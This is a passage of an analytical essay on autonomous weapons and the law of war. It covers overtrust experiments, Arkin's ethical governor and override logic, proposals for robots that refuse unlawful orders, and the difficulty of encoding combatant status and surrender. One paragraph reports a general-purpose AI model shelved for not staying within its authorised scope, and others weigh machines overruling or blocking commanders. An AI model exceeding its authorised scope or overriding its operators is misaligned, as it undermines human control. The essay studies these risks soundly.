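Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, had volunteers play drone operators. The volunteers saw a rapid series of pictures with symbols marking enemies and civilians, then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to say which it was. A robot then gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. The robot's advice was random. When it disagreed, the volunteers reversed their answers in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. The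 volunteers had answered before hearing the robot, so requiring operators to make up their own minds first may not be enough protection against bad advice.

These volunteers were not trained soldiers, and they had to remember pictures that flashed past, which makes anyone doubt themselves. The advice they received was also random, unlike that of a good targeting system. If a system is right 95 times out of 100, deferring to it is usually sensible, and the operator is useful only in the other five cases. To catch those, the operator needs information that the machine lacks, such as a radio message that a relief convoy is on the road, because someone who sees only the same camera picture as the software can add little.

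Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn ran a larger experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI aid, and varied how competent they said the aid was. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and the aid's description also affected people's responses.

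Horowitz and Kahn tested the general public, so the figures for trained troops may differ. Still, the pattern is a concern for armies that want to field these weapons quickly. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions of Ukrainian drones in 30 minutes to a day. Such short courses widen the pool of operators, but they probably leave those operators with the level of knowledge at which overtrust is most likely.

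The Ukrainian defence ministry says its Avengers software detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in video streams and takes 2.2 seconds per item. An operator who trusts the software and looks only where it has placed a mark would miss the other 30%. The ministry does not say how often the software marks something that is not enemy equipment, although that kind of error is more dangerous to civilians.

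People can mislead a decision-maker too, as Ramos's own snipers did on the ridge in Khowst. But an officer can ask snipers what they saw, and they might disagree with each other or sound unsure, while an operator may have no way to find out why a red square is on the screen. A human in the loop is therefore a safeguard only if the operator has time, a separate source of information and permission to say no often. An army could check this by feeding operators known errors during exercises and counting how many they stop.

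### Orders that a soldier must refuse

The rule "obey at all times" requires more obedience from a robot than armies require from soldiers. Customary law requires every combatant to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, one that an ordinary person would recognise as criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Courts can punish a soldier who carries out such an order, and having been ordered to do it is no defence.

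Grimal and Pollard compared the rules of nine states and found that some go much further than this minimum. American and British soldiers have to distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones. German soldiers should also refuse an order if it violates human dignity, is of no use for service or requires more than anyone could reasonably expect of them. Germany's history explains this, since from August 1934 its soldiers swore unconditional obedience to Hitler personally. A robot built to obey every order would give its commander the same unconditional obedience.

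Soldiers who refuse orders they think unlawful take a risk. In 2005 a German court acquitted a major who had refused to work on a NATO software project because it might have supported the invasion of Iraq, which he thought unlawful. A year later the American lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq for the same reason. The court in his case rejected his argument, and he left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge. Soldiers also fear for their careers and fear that their comrades will think them cowards.

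Grimal and Pollard argue that a machine could refuse more reliably because it has none of these fears. They add a legal argument from the duty to take precautions: once a machine can check orders well, that duty will sometimes oblige commanders to use it. In their design, the software checks each order in stages:

1. It authenticates the order, to make sure that it comes from someone entitled to give it.
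2. It assesses distinction, proportionality and precautions, and keeps reassessing them while the attack is under way.
3. It compares the order with the wider law and the rules of engagement, and looks for signs that the person giving it is acting out of revenge or fear.
4. It either lets the order through or refuses it.

A robot can refuse an order in three ways. In passive refusal, it tells the commander about the problem but allows a similar order to follow. In active refusal, it rejects the order but allows others like it. In preventative refusal, it rejects the order and blocks similar ones in future.

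In one of Grimal and Pollard's examples, a humanoid robot receives an order to get information from captured fighters "by any means necessary". They argue that it should ask for clarification and, if it gets none, must refuse to torture the captives. It should refuse even if its government has rewritten the military manual to permit torture, because a manual cannot override a treaty. In another example, a president orders a nuclear launch, and a submarine loses contact with headquarters before its crew can confirm that the order still stands. A wrong order would kill the most people in this case, but Grimal and Pollard would allow the machine only passive refusal, a word of caution that the commander may ignore, because they think strategic decisions should stay with humans.

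They compare their system to the anti-stall mechanism in an aircraft, which corrects a pilot's mistake by pushing the nose down. They acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019. A machine that can overrule people will sometimes do so when they are right. Their proposal also depends on future machines whose decision-making would make them seem conscious. The lock-on software in Ukraine is far from this, since it tracks a shape in a picture and has no information about who ordered the attack or why.

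A simpler power of refusal could still be useful if it let a robot refuse orders to fire but never orders to stop. A robot that wrongly refuses to fire may lose a fight or leave friendly troops exposed, but one that could refuse to stop firing would be much worse, since no general could guarantee a ceasefire. Arkin's design has this asymmetry, since only an order to fire against the rules needs a second person. Preventative refusal is the riskiest form that Grimal and Pollard propose, since a single misjudged order could leave a commander unable to give the next, legitimate one.

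The strongest reason to want robots to refuse some orders is the danger of a criminal commander. A massacre normally needs many participants, and any of them might refuse, warn the victims or testify afterwards. At My Lai in 1968, where American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the troops and a group of civilians and had them flown out. Most of the soldiers there did not stop, so human conscience is an unreliable safeguard, but replacing the soldiers with perfectly obedient robots would remove it.

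Refusal software would help against a rogue officer in an army that otherwise wants to obey the law. It would be much weaker against a criminal government, which controls the programmers and could have them remove it. Grimal and Pollard themselves expect each state to program its machines according to its own practice. Soldiers' consciences are harder to change, and anyone who wants to replace soldiers with obedient machines has to count losing those consciences as a drawback, even if the machines make fewer mistakes in ordinary combat.

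### Software that exceeds its orders

Szelowski claims that robots by their nature cannot go rogue, which implies that the only rogue to worry about is a criminal commander. He expects errors, but thinks the most likely one is a robot failing to shoot or to complete its mission. That view is reasonable for a machine whose every action a programmer has written down, but it does not hold for software that learns its behaviour from training. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped a planned release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

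That model is a general-purpose system, not a weapon, so the comparison is limited. The software that keeps a red square around a truck may follow the wrong truck, but it cannot give itself a new mission. The danger grows as people hand over more of the planning. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army* (2026), Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, denies that Ukraine is building fully autonomous weapons and says that a person still makes the final decision. He also looks forward to drone swarms and to systems that analyse the whole battlefield and propose options. Software with that much freedom could overstep in ways that a target tracker cannot, and developers would learn how well it obeys only in the situations they thought to test.

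An army can limit the damage with controls that the learned software cannot alter, such as a separate circuit that disarms the warhead outside a set area or after a set time. A radio command to stop works only while the link does. Under jamming, the robot has to rely on built-in limits, so somebody must set the area, the time limit and the permitted targets before launch.

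## How would rules of engagement be written into a weapon's software?

The simplest way to write rules of engagement into software is as a checklist. In *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, Singer (2009) gives an example with four yes-or-no questions: whether the target is a T-80 tank, whether it is in a free-fire zone, whether any friendly units are within 200 metres, and whether any civilians are.

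A programmer could write this in a few lines, and an investigator could later see exactly which answers led to the shot. But the list leaves out a lot, including surrender, so the robot would fire on a tank whose crew were climbing out with their hands up. The 200-metre distance is more than a machine gun needs and too little for a large bomb. "No civilians detected" may only mean that the sensors missed them. Singer himself would let robots use only non-lethal weapons on their own, with a human authorising anything lethal.

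Ronald Arkin worked out a much fuller design at the Georgia Institute of Technology for the US Army Research Office. His final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), divides the design into four parts. The ethical governor blocks unlawful attacks just before they happen. A second set of limits applies earlier, to each of the robot's separate behaviours. The ethical adaptor makes the robot more cautious after it has done harm, and the responsibility advisor tells operators what they are answerable for.

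### From sensor readings to an action

Arkin treats everything a robot does as a response to something its sensors register. Arkin and Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, write a single behaviour like this:

β(s) → r

Here s is a stimulus, such as an enemy truck ahead, β (beta) is the behaviour, and r is the response, such as turning towards the truck. A robot has many behaviours, and their responses may conflict, so a second formula combines them:

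ρ = C(G × B(S))

- S is the list of all the stimuli that the sensors currently register.
- B is the list of all the robot's behaviours, so B(S) is the list of their responses.
- G is a list of weights, one for each behaviour.
- C is a coordination function that merges the weighted responses into one, for instance by adding them up or by letting the strongest win.
- ρ (rho) is the result, the action that the robot will carry out.

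Suppose a drone has three behaviours: following its route (weight 1), attacking enemy vehicles (weight 2) and evading anti-aircraft fire (weight 3). Suppose also that the strongest active behaviour determines its overall response, ρ. When the drone flies over an enemy convoy that is not shooting, it has nothing to evade, so ρ is an attack on the convoy. If the convoy opens fire, ρ becomes an evasive turn.

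Nothing in this formula distinguishes a lawful attack from a massacre, so Arkin adds a requirement:

ρ ∉ P(l-unethical), for every ρ that the robot carries out

P is the set of all possible responses, and P(l-unethical) is the subset of all lethal responses that would break the rules. ∉ means "does not belong to". If the controller, the software that produces ρ, proposes a response from the forbidden set, the governor replaces it with the null response, which means no attack.

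Nobody could list the forbidden set in advance, because it would have to contain every impermissible attack in every possible situation. The governor therefore has to test each attack as it is proposed.

### Rules that forbid and rules that oblige

The tests are logical statements called constraints. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes two types. A forbidding constraint bans an attack under certain conditions and comes from the law of war or the rules of engagement. An obliging constraint requires an attack under certain conditions and comes only from the rules of engagement. An example of an obliging constraint is "enemy convoys must be engaged".

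Each constraint is a record containing its type, its source in law or orders, a short and a full description for human readers, a switch that turns it on or off for a mission, and the condition itself in a form that software can evaluate. The condition in the rule protecting cultural property, for example, is "target identified AND target near a cultural landmark", and the ban applies when both parts are true. The robot stores constraints from the law of war in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without special permission from two people. The rules of engagement go into a short-term memory and change with each mission.

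The robot also needs to know what it is looking at. Its perception software labels each object with a pair (p, λ), where p is a class, such as "combatant", and λ (lambda) is how certain the software is of that label. Before the mission, someone sets a threshold τ (tau) for each class. Call the set of active forbidding constraints F and the set of active obliging constraints O. The governor then considers an attack only if:

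(λ ≥ τ) ∧ (∀c ∈ F: ¬c) ∧ (∃c ∈ O: c)

The symbol ∧ means "and", ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one", ∈ means "belonging to" and ¬ means "not". In words, the software's certainty about the target must be high enough, every prohibition must be false, and at least one obligation must be true. Before this test begins, a commander must have authorised lethal force, military necessity must exist, and somebody must have accepted responsibility.

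Singer's checklist fits this form easily. "T-80 in the free-fire zone" would go into O, while "friendly unit within 200 metres" and "civilian within 200 metres" would go into F. The man who walked into a house with a rifle is harder to handle. Suppose the vision software labels him a combatant with a certainty of 0.6 and the threshold is 0.9. The first condition fails, so the robot holds fire. Arkin's design allows it to try to raise the certainty, perhaps by moving to where its camera can see him better. If he then fires at the patrol from a window and the certainty rises to 0.97, an obligation to engage people who attack the patrol may apply, but a prohibition on firing into dwellings could still stop the shot.

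When the army sets the confidence threshold, it chooses how many mistakes it will accept. If the vision software's confidence scores are accurate, up to one in ten of the targets that pass a threshold of 0.9 may be something else.

The robot does not fire unless someone has written an obligation that covers the situation. This is stricter than the law, which lets a soldier attack many people whom no order obliges him to attack and would allow the robot the same freedom. In their paper on the responsibility advisor, Arkin and colleagues concede that permission alone might be adequate, but they want to be able to trace every shot to an instruction that a named person approved.

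This also affects what happens when a programmer forgets a rule. A missing obligation makes the robot hold fire when it should attack, which may lose a battle or get friendly troops killed. A missing prohibition lets it fire where it should not, but only at something an obligation covers. If the only obligation is to engage enemy tanks, a forgotten rule about schools matters only when a tank is near a school. If the obligation is to engage armed men, the same omission could be deadly on any street. A gap in the prohibitions can therefore do less harm when the list of obligations is short and specific.

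Arkin and colleagues also leave out self-defence, a reason soldiers often give for killing civilians by mistake. They argue that a robot should value civilian lives above its own survival, though it may still defend soldiers under attack. According to Singer, the Pentagon had instead claimed that its drones had a right to defend themselves and could even fire first on an anti-aircraft radar that had detected them.

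### How the governor checks an attack

The name comes from James Watt's governor, a mechanical device that kept a steam engine within a safe range of speeds. Engineers can add Arkin's version to the end of an existing control system, between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that fires. It works in steps:

1. The controller proposes an attack.
2. An evidence generator combines the proposal with the sensor data, the mission's map and any outside intelligence. It turns these into plain statements, such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility". It does this again each time the controller proposes an action.
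3. The governor fetches every active constraint from both memories.
4. A logic interpreter tests the prohibitions. If any of them is true, the governor blocks the attack. If the reason is that the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly forces to take him prisoner.
5. The interpreter tests the obligations. If none of them is true, the robot does not fire and carries on with its mission.
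6. If the attack has passed both tests, a collateral damage estimator looks for a weapon and a firing position that keep civilian harm within limits. If it finds none, the governor blocks the attack.
7. A component called the lethality permitter releases the attack or turns it into a non-lethal action. When the governor has blocked an attack, it reports which rule was responsible, so that the robot's planning software or a human commander can change the plan.

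The last step is the main practical advantage over a neural network that has learned when to fire. Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that explicit logic lets a person see the reasoning behind a decision, while deep learning may give good results without an explanation afterwards. The logic can be simple, as in the prototype, which used statements joined by words such as AND.

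The governor checks attacks one at a time, but similar logic can check a whole mission before launch. Planners write the mission in a structured command language, and a program translates it into statements it can test against ethical constraints. This catches a route or task that breaks a rule from the start, but it cannot account for a bus that drives into the target area an hour later, so a robot that fires on its own would still need something like the governor on board.

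### Choosing a weapon and a firing position

Proportionality is harder to express in yes-or-no statements because it compares two quantities. In Arkin's estimator, a human assigns each target a level of military necessity from 1 to 5, which determines how much civilian harm is allowed. Level 1 allows no collateral damage, level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 allow up to medium damage, and level 5 allows high damage as well. Arkin and colleagues chose these values only for illustration. Even if such a table could stand in for the legal duty, level 5 is worrying because it sets no ceiling, so once a commander assigns it to a target, only the prohibitions can stop the attack.

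The estimator starts with the weapon that is most effective against the target. It finds every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target, rejects those that break a prohibition, and estimates the damage to buildings and the number of casualties for each remaining position. It keeps the position with the least harm. If that harm exceeds the limit, the estimator repeats the search with the next most effective weapon. If no weapon has an acceptable position, the governor blocks the attack.

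The figures for the simulated weapons were also hypothetical. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles they were:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius of civilian casualties | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 (500-pound bomb) | 90% | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

Arkin and colleagues base this step on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. Under the older doctrine of double effect, an attacker may accept civilian deaths that he foresees but does not intend, as long as they are proportionate. Walzer also requires the attacker to try to reduce those deaths and to make some sacrifice to do so. The estimator applies this principle when it chooses a position, by searching for the least harmful one, but not when it chooses a weapon. There it selects the most effective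 weapon that stays under the ceiling, even if a weaker one would kill nobody.

### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin and colleagues tried the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for planning robot missions. The robot was an unmanned aircraft with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs, flying a set route over two kill zones. Its orders allowed it to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside these zones. The targets had a military necessity of 2, so the governor could accept only low collateral damage. The researchers set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that any restraint would come from the governor.

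In one scenario, the aircraft found a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone, and the controller ordered an attack. The evidence generator produced four relevant statements: the target was in the kill zone, the software had identified it, it was a group of soldiers, and it was near a cultural landmark. The last statement was enough to forbid the attack under the rule on cultural property, so the governor blocked it and reported the reason. The scenario resembles a 2006 event in which the American military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral.

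The governor reached the same result as the real commanders only because the funeral took place in a cemetery. Funerals usually attract relatives and neighbours, many of them civilians, and a person would think of those civilians first. In the simulation, everyone at the cemetery was an enemy soldier. If the same group had held the ceremony in an open field, none of the paper's three prohibitions (on attacks outside the mission area, on cultural property and on hospitals) would have applied, and the governor would have gone on to choose a weapon.

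In the other scenario, the aircraft found an enemy convoy in the second kill zone, with a hospital nearby to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The obligation to engage enemy convoys applied, and at first no prohibition did. The estimator picked the GBU-12 bomb and started testing release positions. It rejected one because the bomb would have damaged the hospital, and others because the convoy was not important enough to justify damaging the apartment building. It then found a position that spared both buildings, and the governor allowed the attack, although the bomb might kill anyone in the taxi.

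This outcome seems harder to defend given the other weapons in the table. A Hellfire had a civilian casualty radius of only 20 feet, so it would not have harmed the people in the taxi unless the taxi was right beside a truck. One missile had a 20% chance of destroying the convoy, but if the chances are independent, all four together had a 59% chance. A commander who took Walzer's principle seriously might well have preferred that to a 90% chance with a bomb that could kill the people in the taxi. The estimator never compared the two options because the bomb had already passed its test.

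The researchers supplied the facts that are hardest to obtain in war. The simulation identified the enemy people and vehicles for the governor. The map showed the cemetery, the hospital and the apartment building, and the software had the blast radius of every weapon and the importance of every target. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that accurate identification is a major assumption of the work, though they believe machines will eventually achieve it despite the fog of war. The demonstrations therefore show that the logic runs and gives the intended results in two scenes the researchers designed, but not how often a real aircraft would mistake a wedding for a group of soldiers.

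In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin calls the work very preliminary and lists remaining problems, including how to turn treaties into a form that machines can use and how to tell combatants from non-combatants better than people can. He expects robots to outperform soldiers at making this distinction one day, though the simulations did not show this. He told Weng that his group never tried to encode all the laws of war and never meant to field the system. He would restrict such weapons to narrow tasks, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, in intense fighting between states, and would keep them out of counter-insurgency.

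### After the weapon has done harm

An attack can pass every test and still kill more people than the estimator predicted. Arkin designed the ethical adaptor for this case and based it on a model of guilt. Guilt makes people less likely to repeat an action that turned out badly, and a calculation can have a similar effect on a robot without feelings.

After an attack, the robot compares the damage it can observe with the damage it predicted. If it is worse, the robot becomes less likely to fire in similar circumstances. For example, if the estimator predicted no civilian casualties from bombing a depot, but the drone's camera then shows four people lying in the road, the drone becomes less likely to attack similar depots. Arkin told Weng that if this keeps happening, the robot will eventually stop engaging targets altogether.

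Arkin is much more cautious about other kinds of learning. A robot that learned freely in the field might come to count more things as targets, so he wants no machine learning during missions. In the paper on the responsibility advisor, Arkin and colleagues rule out any learned change to the constraints during a mission, and the advisor must explain each change to the operator before the next one. This is consistent with what he told Weng if the robot becomes more reluctant to fire during the flight but its rules stay the same until it is back at base.

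Because the adaptor can only make the robot more cautious, an error in it is unlikely to cause a massacre. But it has no effect until at least one attack has gone wrong, and it works only if the robot can detect what went wrong. A drone's camera may show a collapsed roof but not the family underneath. The observed damage then matches the prediction, and the robot goes on firing. An army could reduce this problem by feeding in reports from people on the ground, but those reports might arrive days later.

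### When people overrule the rules

One of the responsibility advisor's two jobs is the sign-off before a mission, which Arkin and colleagues tested on the Taliban funeral and a second case. The second case came from video footage of an American Apache helicopter firing on three men planting a roadside bomb. The helicopter killed two and wounded the third, and the pilot was then ordered to kill the wounded man. When an operator prepared a similar mission for a drone, the program displayed the rules on prisoners and the wounded.

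Its other job is to control overrides during the mission. The governor keeps a variable called permission-to-fire, which is either true or false, and an operator can reverse it. Arkin and colleagues use the logical function "exclusive or", written ⊕:

final permission = governor's setting ⊕ operator's override

The result is true only if the two values differ. If the operator does nothing, the weapon can fire only when the governor permits it. If the operator overrides the governor, the weapon can fire when the governor forbids it and cannot fire when the governor permits it.

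One person can stop the weapon, but unblocking a forbidden attack takes two, ideally the operator and his immediate superior. The operator must first read and tick off every rule that the attack would break. Once the two have overridden the governor, Arkin and colleagues regard the machine as an extension of the soldiers who control it, and no longer as an autonomous robot.

The formula itself has a weakness, because the same operator signal stops the weapon when the governor permits fire and lets it fire when the governor doesn't. Suppose an operator overrides the governor to protect a farmer whom only he has noticed. A second later, the convoy moves next to a hospital and the governor withdraws its permission. If the software still holds the operator's override as true, the two values now differ, and the weapon can fire even though the operator wants it to stop and the governor forbids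 fire. The rule requiring two people would prevent this only if the software checked it again whenever the governor changed its setting. It would be safer to have two separate controls, with the stop always overriding the other. Arkin's description to Communications of the ACM sounds closer to this, since he compares the stop control to a big red button.

In considering whether anyone should be able to override a robot's rules, Arkin and colleagues start from Walzer's view that a leader facing an imminent catastrophe may have to override the law of war and bear the guilt. They would never let the robot make that decision, and they reject an earlier suggestion that machines might set their rules aside in certain emergencies. They accept that a human commander might need the power to override the rules, but say it may be wiser to leave the override out entirely, so that the system can err only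 by not firing.

They say unequivocally that a robot may refuse an unethical order. In Arkin's online survey for the Army, which covered soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and members of the public and closed in October 2007, 59% of respondents thought that an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical. Yet 56% thought it unacceptable for such a robot to take a human life in either open warfare or covert operations. The typical respondent was an educated American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots, so the survey cannot show what soldiers or civilians in general think. It suggests that people may welcome a robot that can refuse orders without wanting it to be able to kill.

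### Scoring a weapon on compliance

The governor was a single prototype, and its designers judged it by whether it did what they expected in two scenes. An army that wanted to buy such a system would need a more general test. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the Pentagon, has a programme to develop one. It is called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, or ASIMOV, the surname of the novelist whose fictional robots had to obey three laws. The programme aims to create benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it, but it does not supply rules for weapons to follow.

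Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose giving each weapon an "Autonomous Readiness Level" for a particular use, with a separate score on each of the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI. Those principles require systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. DARPA funded the work, and the team comes from Georgia Tech, Penn State University and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

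Each score has a number and sometimes a letter. A 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and a 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers show percentage improvements over that minimum. The letters mark abilities beyond what the law requires. An A means the weapon applies Walzer's principle of double intention, and a B means it takes account of honour, perhaps by abandoning an attack that would be lawful but shameful. Other letters cover help with difficult choices, such as how to deal with child soldiers, and assurance that the war itself is just.

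To calculate a score, the team starts with the claim that the weapon acts ethically, which nobody can test directly. They split it into five claims, one for each principle, and keep splitting until they reach claims that someone can check against evidence. They call the result an ethics knowledge graph. A claim near the bottom might be that the weapon identified the hospital in a given simulated flight.

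Three quantities then determine the result. Before any simulation starts, the team sets ethical difficulty based on the task, and ethical capability based on the weapon's design and test records. The third quantity, ethical activity, depends on what the weapon does in many simulated variations of the same mission. The paper illustrates the method with the 2009 convoy, again between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi. A variation might move the taxi or fill the road with people, although the paper does not list the variations it would use.

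This improves on the 2009 demonstrations in two ways. Testing many variations can expose failures that would not appear in two hand-made scenes. The scheme also tests identification, since it records how well the weapon senses its targets and reasons about their surroundings, as well as whether it makes the right decision to fire. However, the sensors would be working on simulated scenes, which may be much cleaner than a real street full of smoke.

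It is also unclear what it would mean for a weapon to score as 50% better than legal. If it meant half as many expected civilian deaths, the score would be useful, but commanders would need to know that, or they might read a 3 as general permission to use the weapon. The paper gives no formula for combining the three quantities, so it is hard to tell how much a good design record could make up for bad behaviour in simulation. Two of the four authors work for a company that makes weapons, which is a good reason to have someone else run the tests.

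The scheme is also at an early stage. The paper describes its example knowledge graph as still under development and reports no scores for any weapon. The researchers hope that commanders will one day use the scores to deploy autonomous weapons with justified confidence. The scores would then have to predict how weapons behave outside the simulator, and the researchers have not yet tested whether they do.

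## Can the terms of the law of war be turned into conditions a program can test?

The ethical governor works on statements such as "target is a combatant" or "target is near a hospital". Its logic is simple, so the hard part of encoding the law is establishing whether those statements are true. In a chapter for UNODA (2017), the United Nations' disarmament office, Arkin lists four difficulties. Legal and ethical rules use abstract language. Their conditions are imprecise and may mean different things in different contexts. Even when a rule plainly applies, the action it requires may be unclear. Two rules may also conflict, with no indication of which takes priority.

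Some conditions are easier to test. To test "inside the permitted area", software only has to compare two sets of coordinates. Arkin describes an underwater vehicle from the US Naval Postgraduate School that keeps out of forbidden regions while it completes a search. Coordinates are little help with legal terms that depend on what a person is doing and why, or on what else an army could have done.

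### Tanks, hotels and borrowed lorries

An object can be a lawful target because of its nature, location, purpose or use. Tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars are military by nature. Their shape, heat or radio emissions differ from those of most civilian objects, and a tank will almost certainly still be military an hour after the commander launches the weapon. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that responds to the sonar signature of a type of enemy submarine and that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger.

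The other three grounds are much harder to test. An object that is military by use is a target only during that use, such as a hotel while troops are sleeping in it or a civilian lorry while an army is borrowing it to carry soldiers to the front. The lorry gives the same sensor readings the day before and the day after, and a target profile for such lorries would also match those in which families are fleeing. For an object that is military by purpose, such as a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, the attacker has to work out what the enemy intends, and no sensor measures that. The ICRC therefore recommends a treaty that would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

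Even a tank is not always a lawful target, because destroying it must offer a definite advantage at the time. A tank that the weapon detects may be a burnt-out wreck or a monument. A programmer could rule out both by requiring a warm engine, but the weapon would then ignore a working tank that had been waiting in ambush since the previous night.

### Civilians who join the fighting

A camera can detect a uniform, but many fighters don't wear one, and some people in uniform are protected, such as medics. Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities are even harder to identify, because they lose their protection through their actions. Under the ICRC's guidance, an act must meet three criteria to count as direct participation.

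| Criterion | What the act must do | Example that meets it | Similar example that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of harm | Be likely to harm a side's military operations, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects | Passing on the position of troops for an attack | Refusing to act as a lookout |
| Direct causation | Cause the harm in one step, or form an integral part of an operation that does | Driving ammunition to a firing position at the front | Driving ammunition from a factory to a port |
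| Belligerent nexus | Be designed to help one side by harming the other | Blocking a road to delay government troops | Blocking the same road while fleeing |

The examples in each row can look alike on camera. Software could separate the two ammunition drivers if it knew the route and where the guns were. It would then have to treat the second lorry as a lawful target but its driver as a civilian whose death counts as civilian harm. Software would struggle more with another case that experts discussed while the ICRC was preparing its guidance. A woman repeatedly peeked into a building where troops had taken cover, to show the attacking force where they were. The case depended on how important her information was to the attack, but a camera would record only a woman looking through a doorway.

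The guidance makes the programmer's task easier in one respect. Belligerent nexus concerns the objective purpose of an act, so a program does not have to infer the person's state of mind. The experts agreed almost unanimously that soldiers cannot reliably determine a civilian's motives during an operation. The purpose can still be hard to observe. A civilian who shoots at marauding soldiers to stop them looting or killing is defending himself and keeps his protection. A microphone and a thermal camera can detect gunfire quite well, but gunfire alone does not prove that the person firing is a lawful target.

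The guidance also allows an attack on a member of an organised armed group for as long as his continuing role is to fight, but not on a farmer who fought yesterday and has gone home. A picture of the two men buying bread cannot show which is which. An army would need intelligence about each of them, and if it loaded that intelligence into the weapon as a list of names and faces, people rather than the weapon would have chosen the targets.

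Lawyers also disagree about the criteria. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, argues that the ICRC gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity and recognises too few acts as direct participation. Two allied armies could therefore encode different tests in good faith, and one army's robot would fire where the other's would not. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) considers the newer case of civilians who set up groups of autonomous software agents to carry out cyber attacks. To decide whether such a civilian's act was an integral part of a concrete operation, lawyers would need some measure of how much of the attack the civilian had fixed in advance. They have no such measure for a programmer to encode.

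### Hostile intent

Soldiers often fire because they think someone is about to attack, or has "hostile intent". The experts who worked on the ICRC's guidance agreed that this term belongs to national rules of engagement, not the law of war, and they thought it unhelpful, confusing or even dangerous to use it to define direct participation in hostilities. Rules of engagement may also allow self-defence against someone who is taking no part in the war, such as an armed robber. A programmer would therefore need one condition for lawful targets and another for self-defence.

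Suppose a car is 100 metres from a checkpoint and approaching at 60 kilometres an hour, so it will arrive in six seconds. Sensors can measure its speed and distance very accurately and record that it has not slowed down at the warning sign. The driver may be a suicide bomber, a man with bad brakes, or a father taking a sick child to hospital. A program can test the rule "Fire if a car crosses the line at more than 40 kilometres an hour", but a robot following that rule would kill the father as well as the bomber.

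### Surrender and wounds

According to the ICRC's online casebook, a fighter who has been captured, is surrendering or is too badly hurt to defend himself is hors de combat only if he refrains from any hostile act and does not try to escape. The ICRC's examples of surrender, such as raised hands and discarded weapons, end with "any other suitable fashion", so no programmer can compile a complete list of gestures.

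Buchan's *Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (2018) derives a test from state practice:

1. Has the person done something that clearly shows he no longer intends to fight?
2. In the circumstances, is it reasonable to expect the opposing force to notice it?
3. Has he submitted unconditionally to his captor's authority?

Software that estimates body posture can help with the first step, since raised arms are fairly easy to detect, but other movements are ambiguous. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder it.

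If the second step depends on what the opposing force could notice, an army that sends a robot with poor cameras could claim that nobody could have noticed the surrender. The ICRC's position closes part of this loophole. The ICRC holds that using weapons against people may break the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors if the weapons cannot recognise a clear surrender or a helpless enemy, especially if an army uses them in swarms.

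The third step assumes a captor, but a small drone cannot take anyone prisoner. If a fighter raises his hands to it and no troops are nearby, he can either stand there until its battery runs out or walk away, and software might classify walking away as an attempt to escape.

Wounded people are just as hard to classify. They may lie still, wave their arms in pain or crawl towards the enemy to get medical help. A thermal camera shows a warm body on the ground, which could be a wounded person or a sniper.

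### When software is right 95% of the time

Suppose these problems went away and a person's appearance did reveal whether he was a fighter. A drone has 1,000 people in view, 20 of them fighters, and its software classifies 95% of each group correctly.

- It flags 19 of the 20 fighters and misses one.
- It correctly clears 931 of the 980 civilians and wrongly flags 49.

The software has flagged 68 people, but only 19 of them (28%) are fighters. A weapon that killed everyone the software flagged would kill about five civilians for every two fighters.

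The result is bad because there are far more civilians than fighters, so even a small error rate among civilians produces many mistakes. For 95% of the flagged people to be fighters, the software would have to flag no more than one civilian along with the 19 fighters. That is an error rate of about one civilian in 1,000, compared with one in 20 now. Engineers can make the software stricter, but then it usually misses more fighters. If it caught only 10 of the 20, it could misclassify no more than about one civilian in 1,900 and still meet the 95% target.

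The number of civilians also affects how reliable the confidence threshold in Arkin's design is. If engineers calibrated the software on pictures of equal numbers of fighters and civilians, a score of 0.95 would mean that 19 out of 20 people with that score in those pictures were fighters. In the crowd, where one person in 50 is a fighter, the same score would mean a 28% chance that the man is a fighter, yet he would still pass a threshold of 0.9. The software could correct for this if someone entered the proportion of fighters in the crowd, but in a war against insurgents that figure is a guess.

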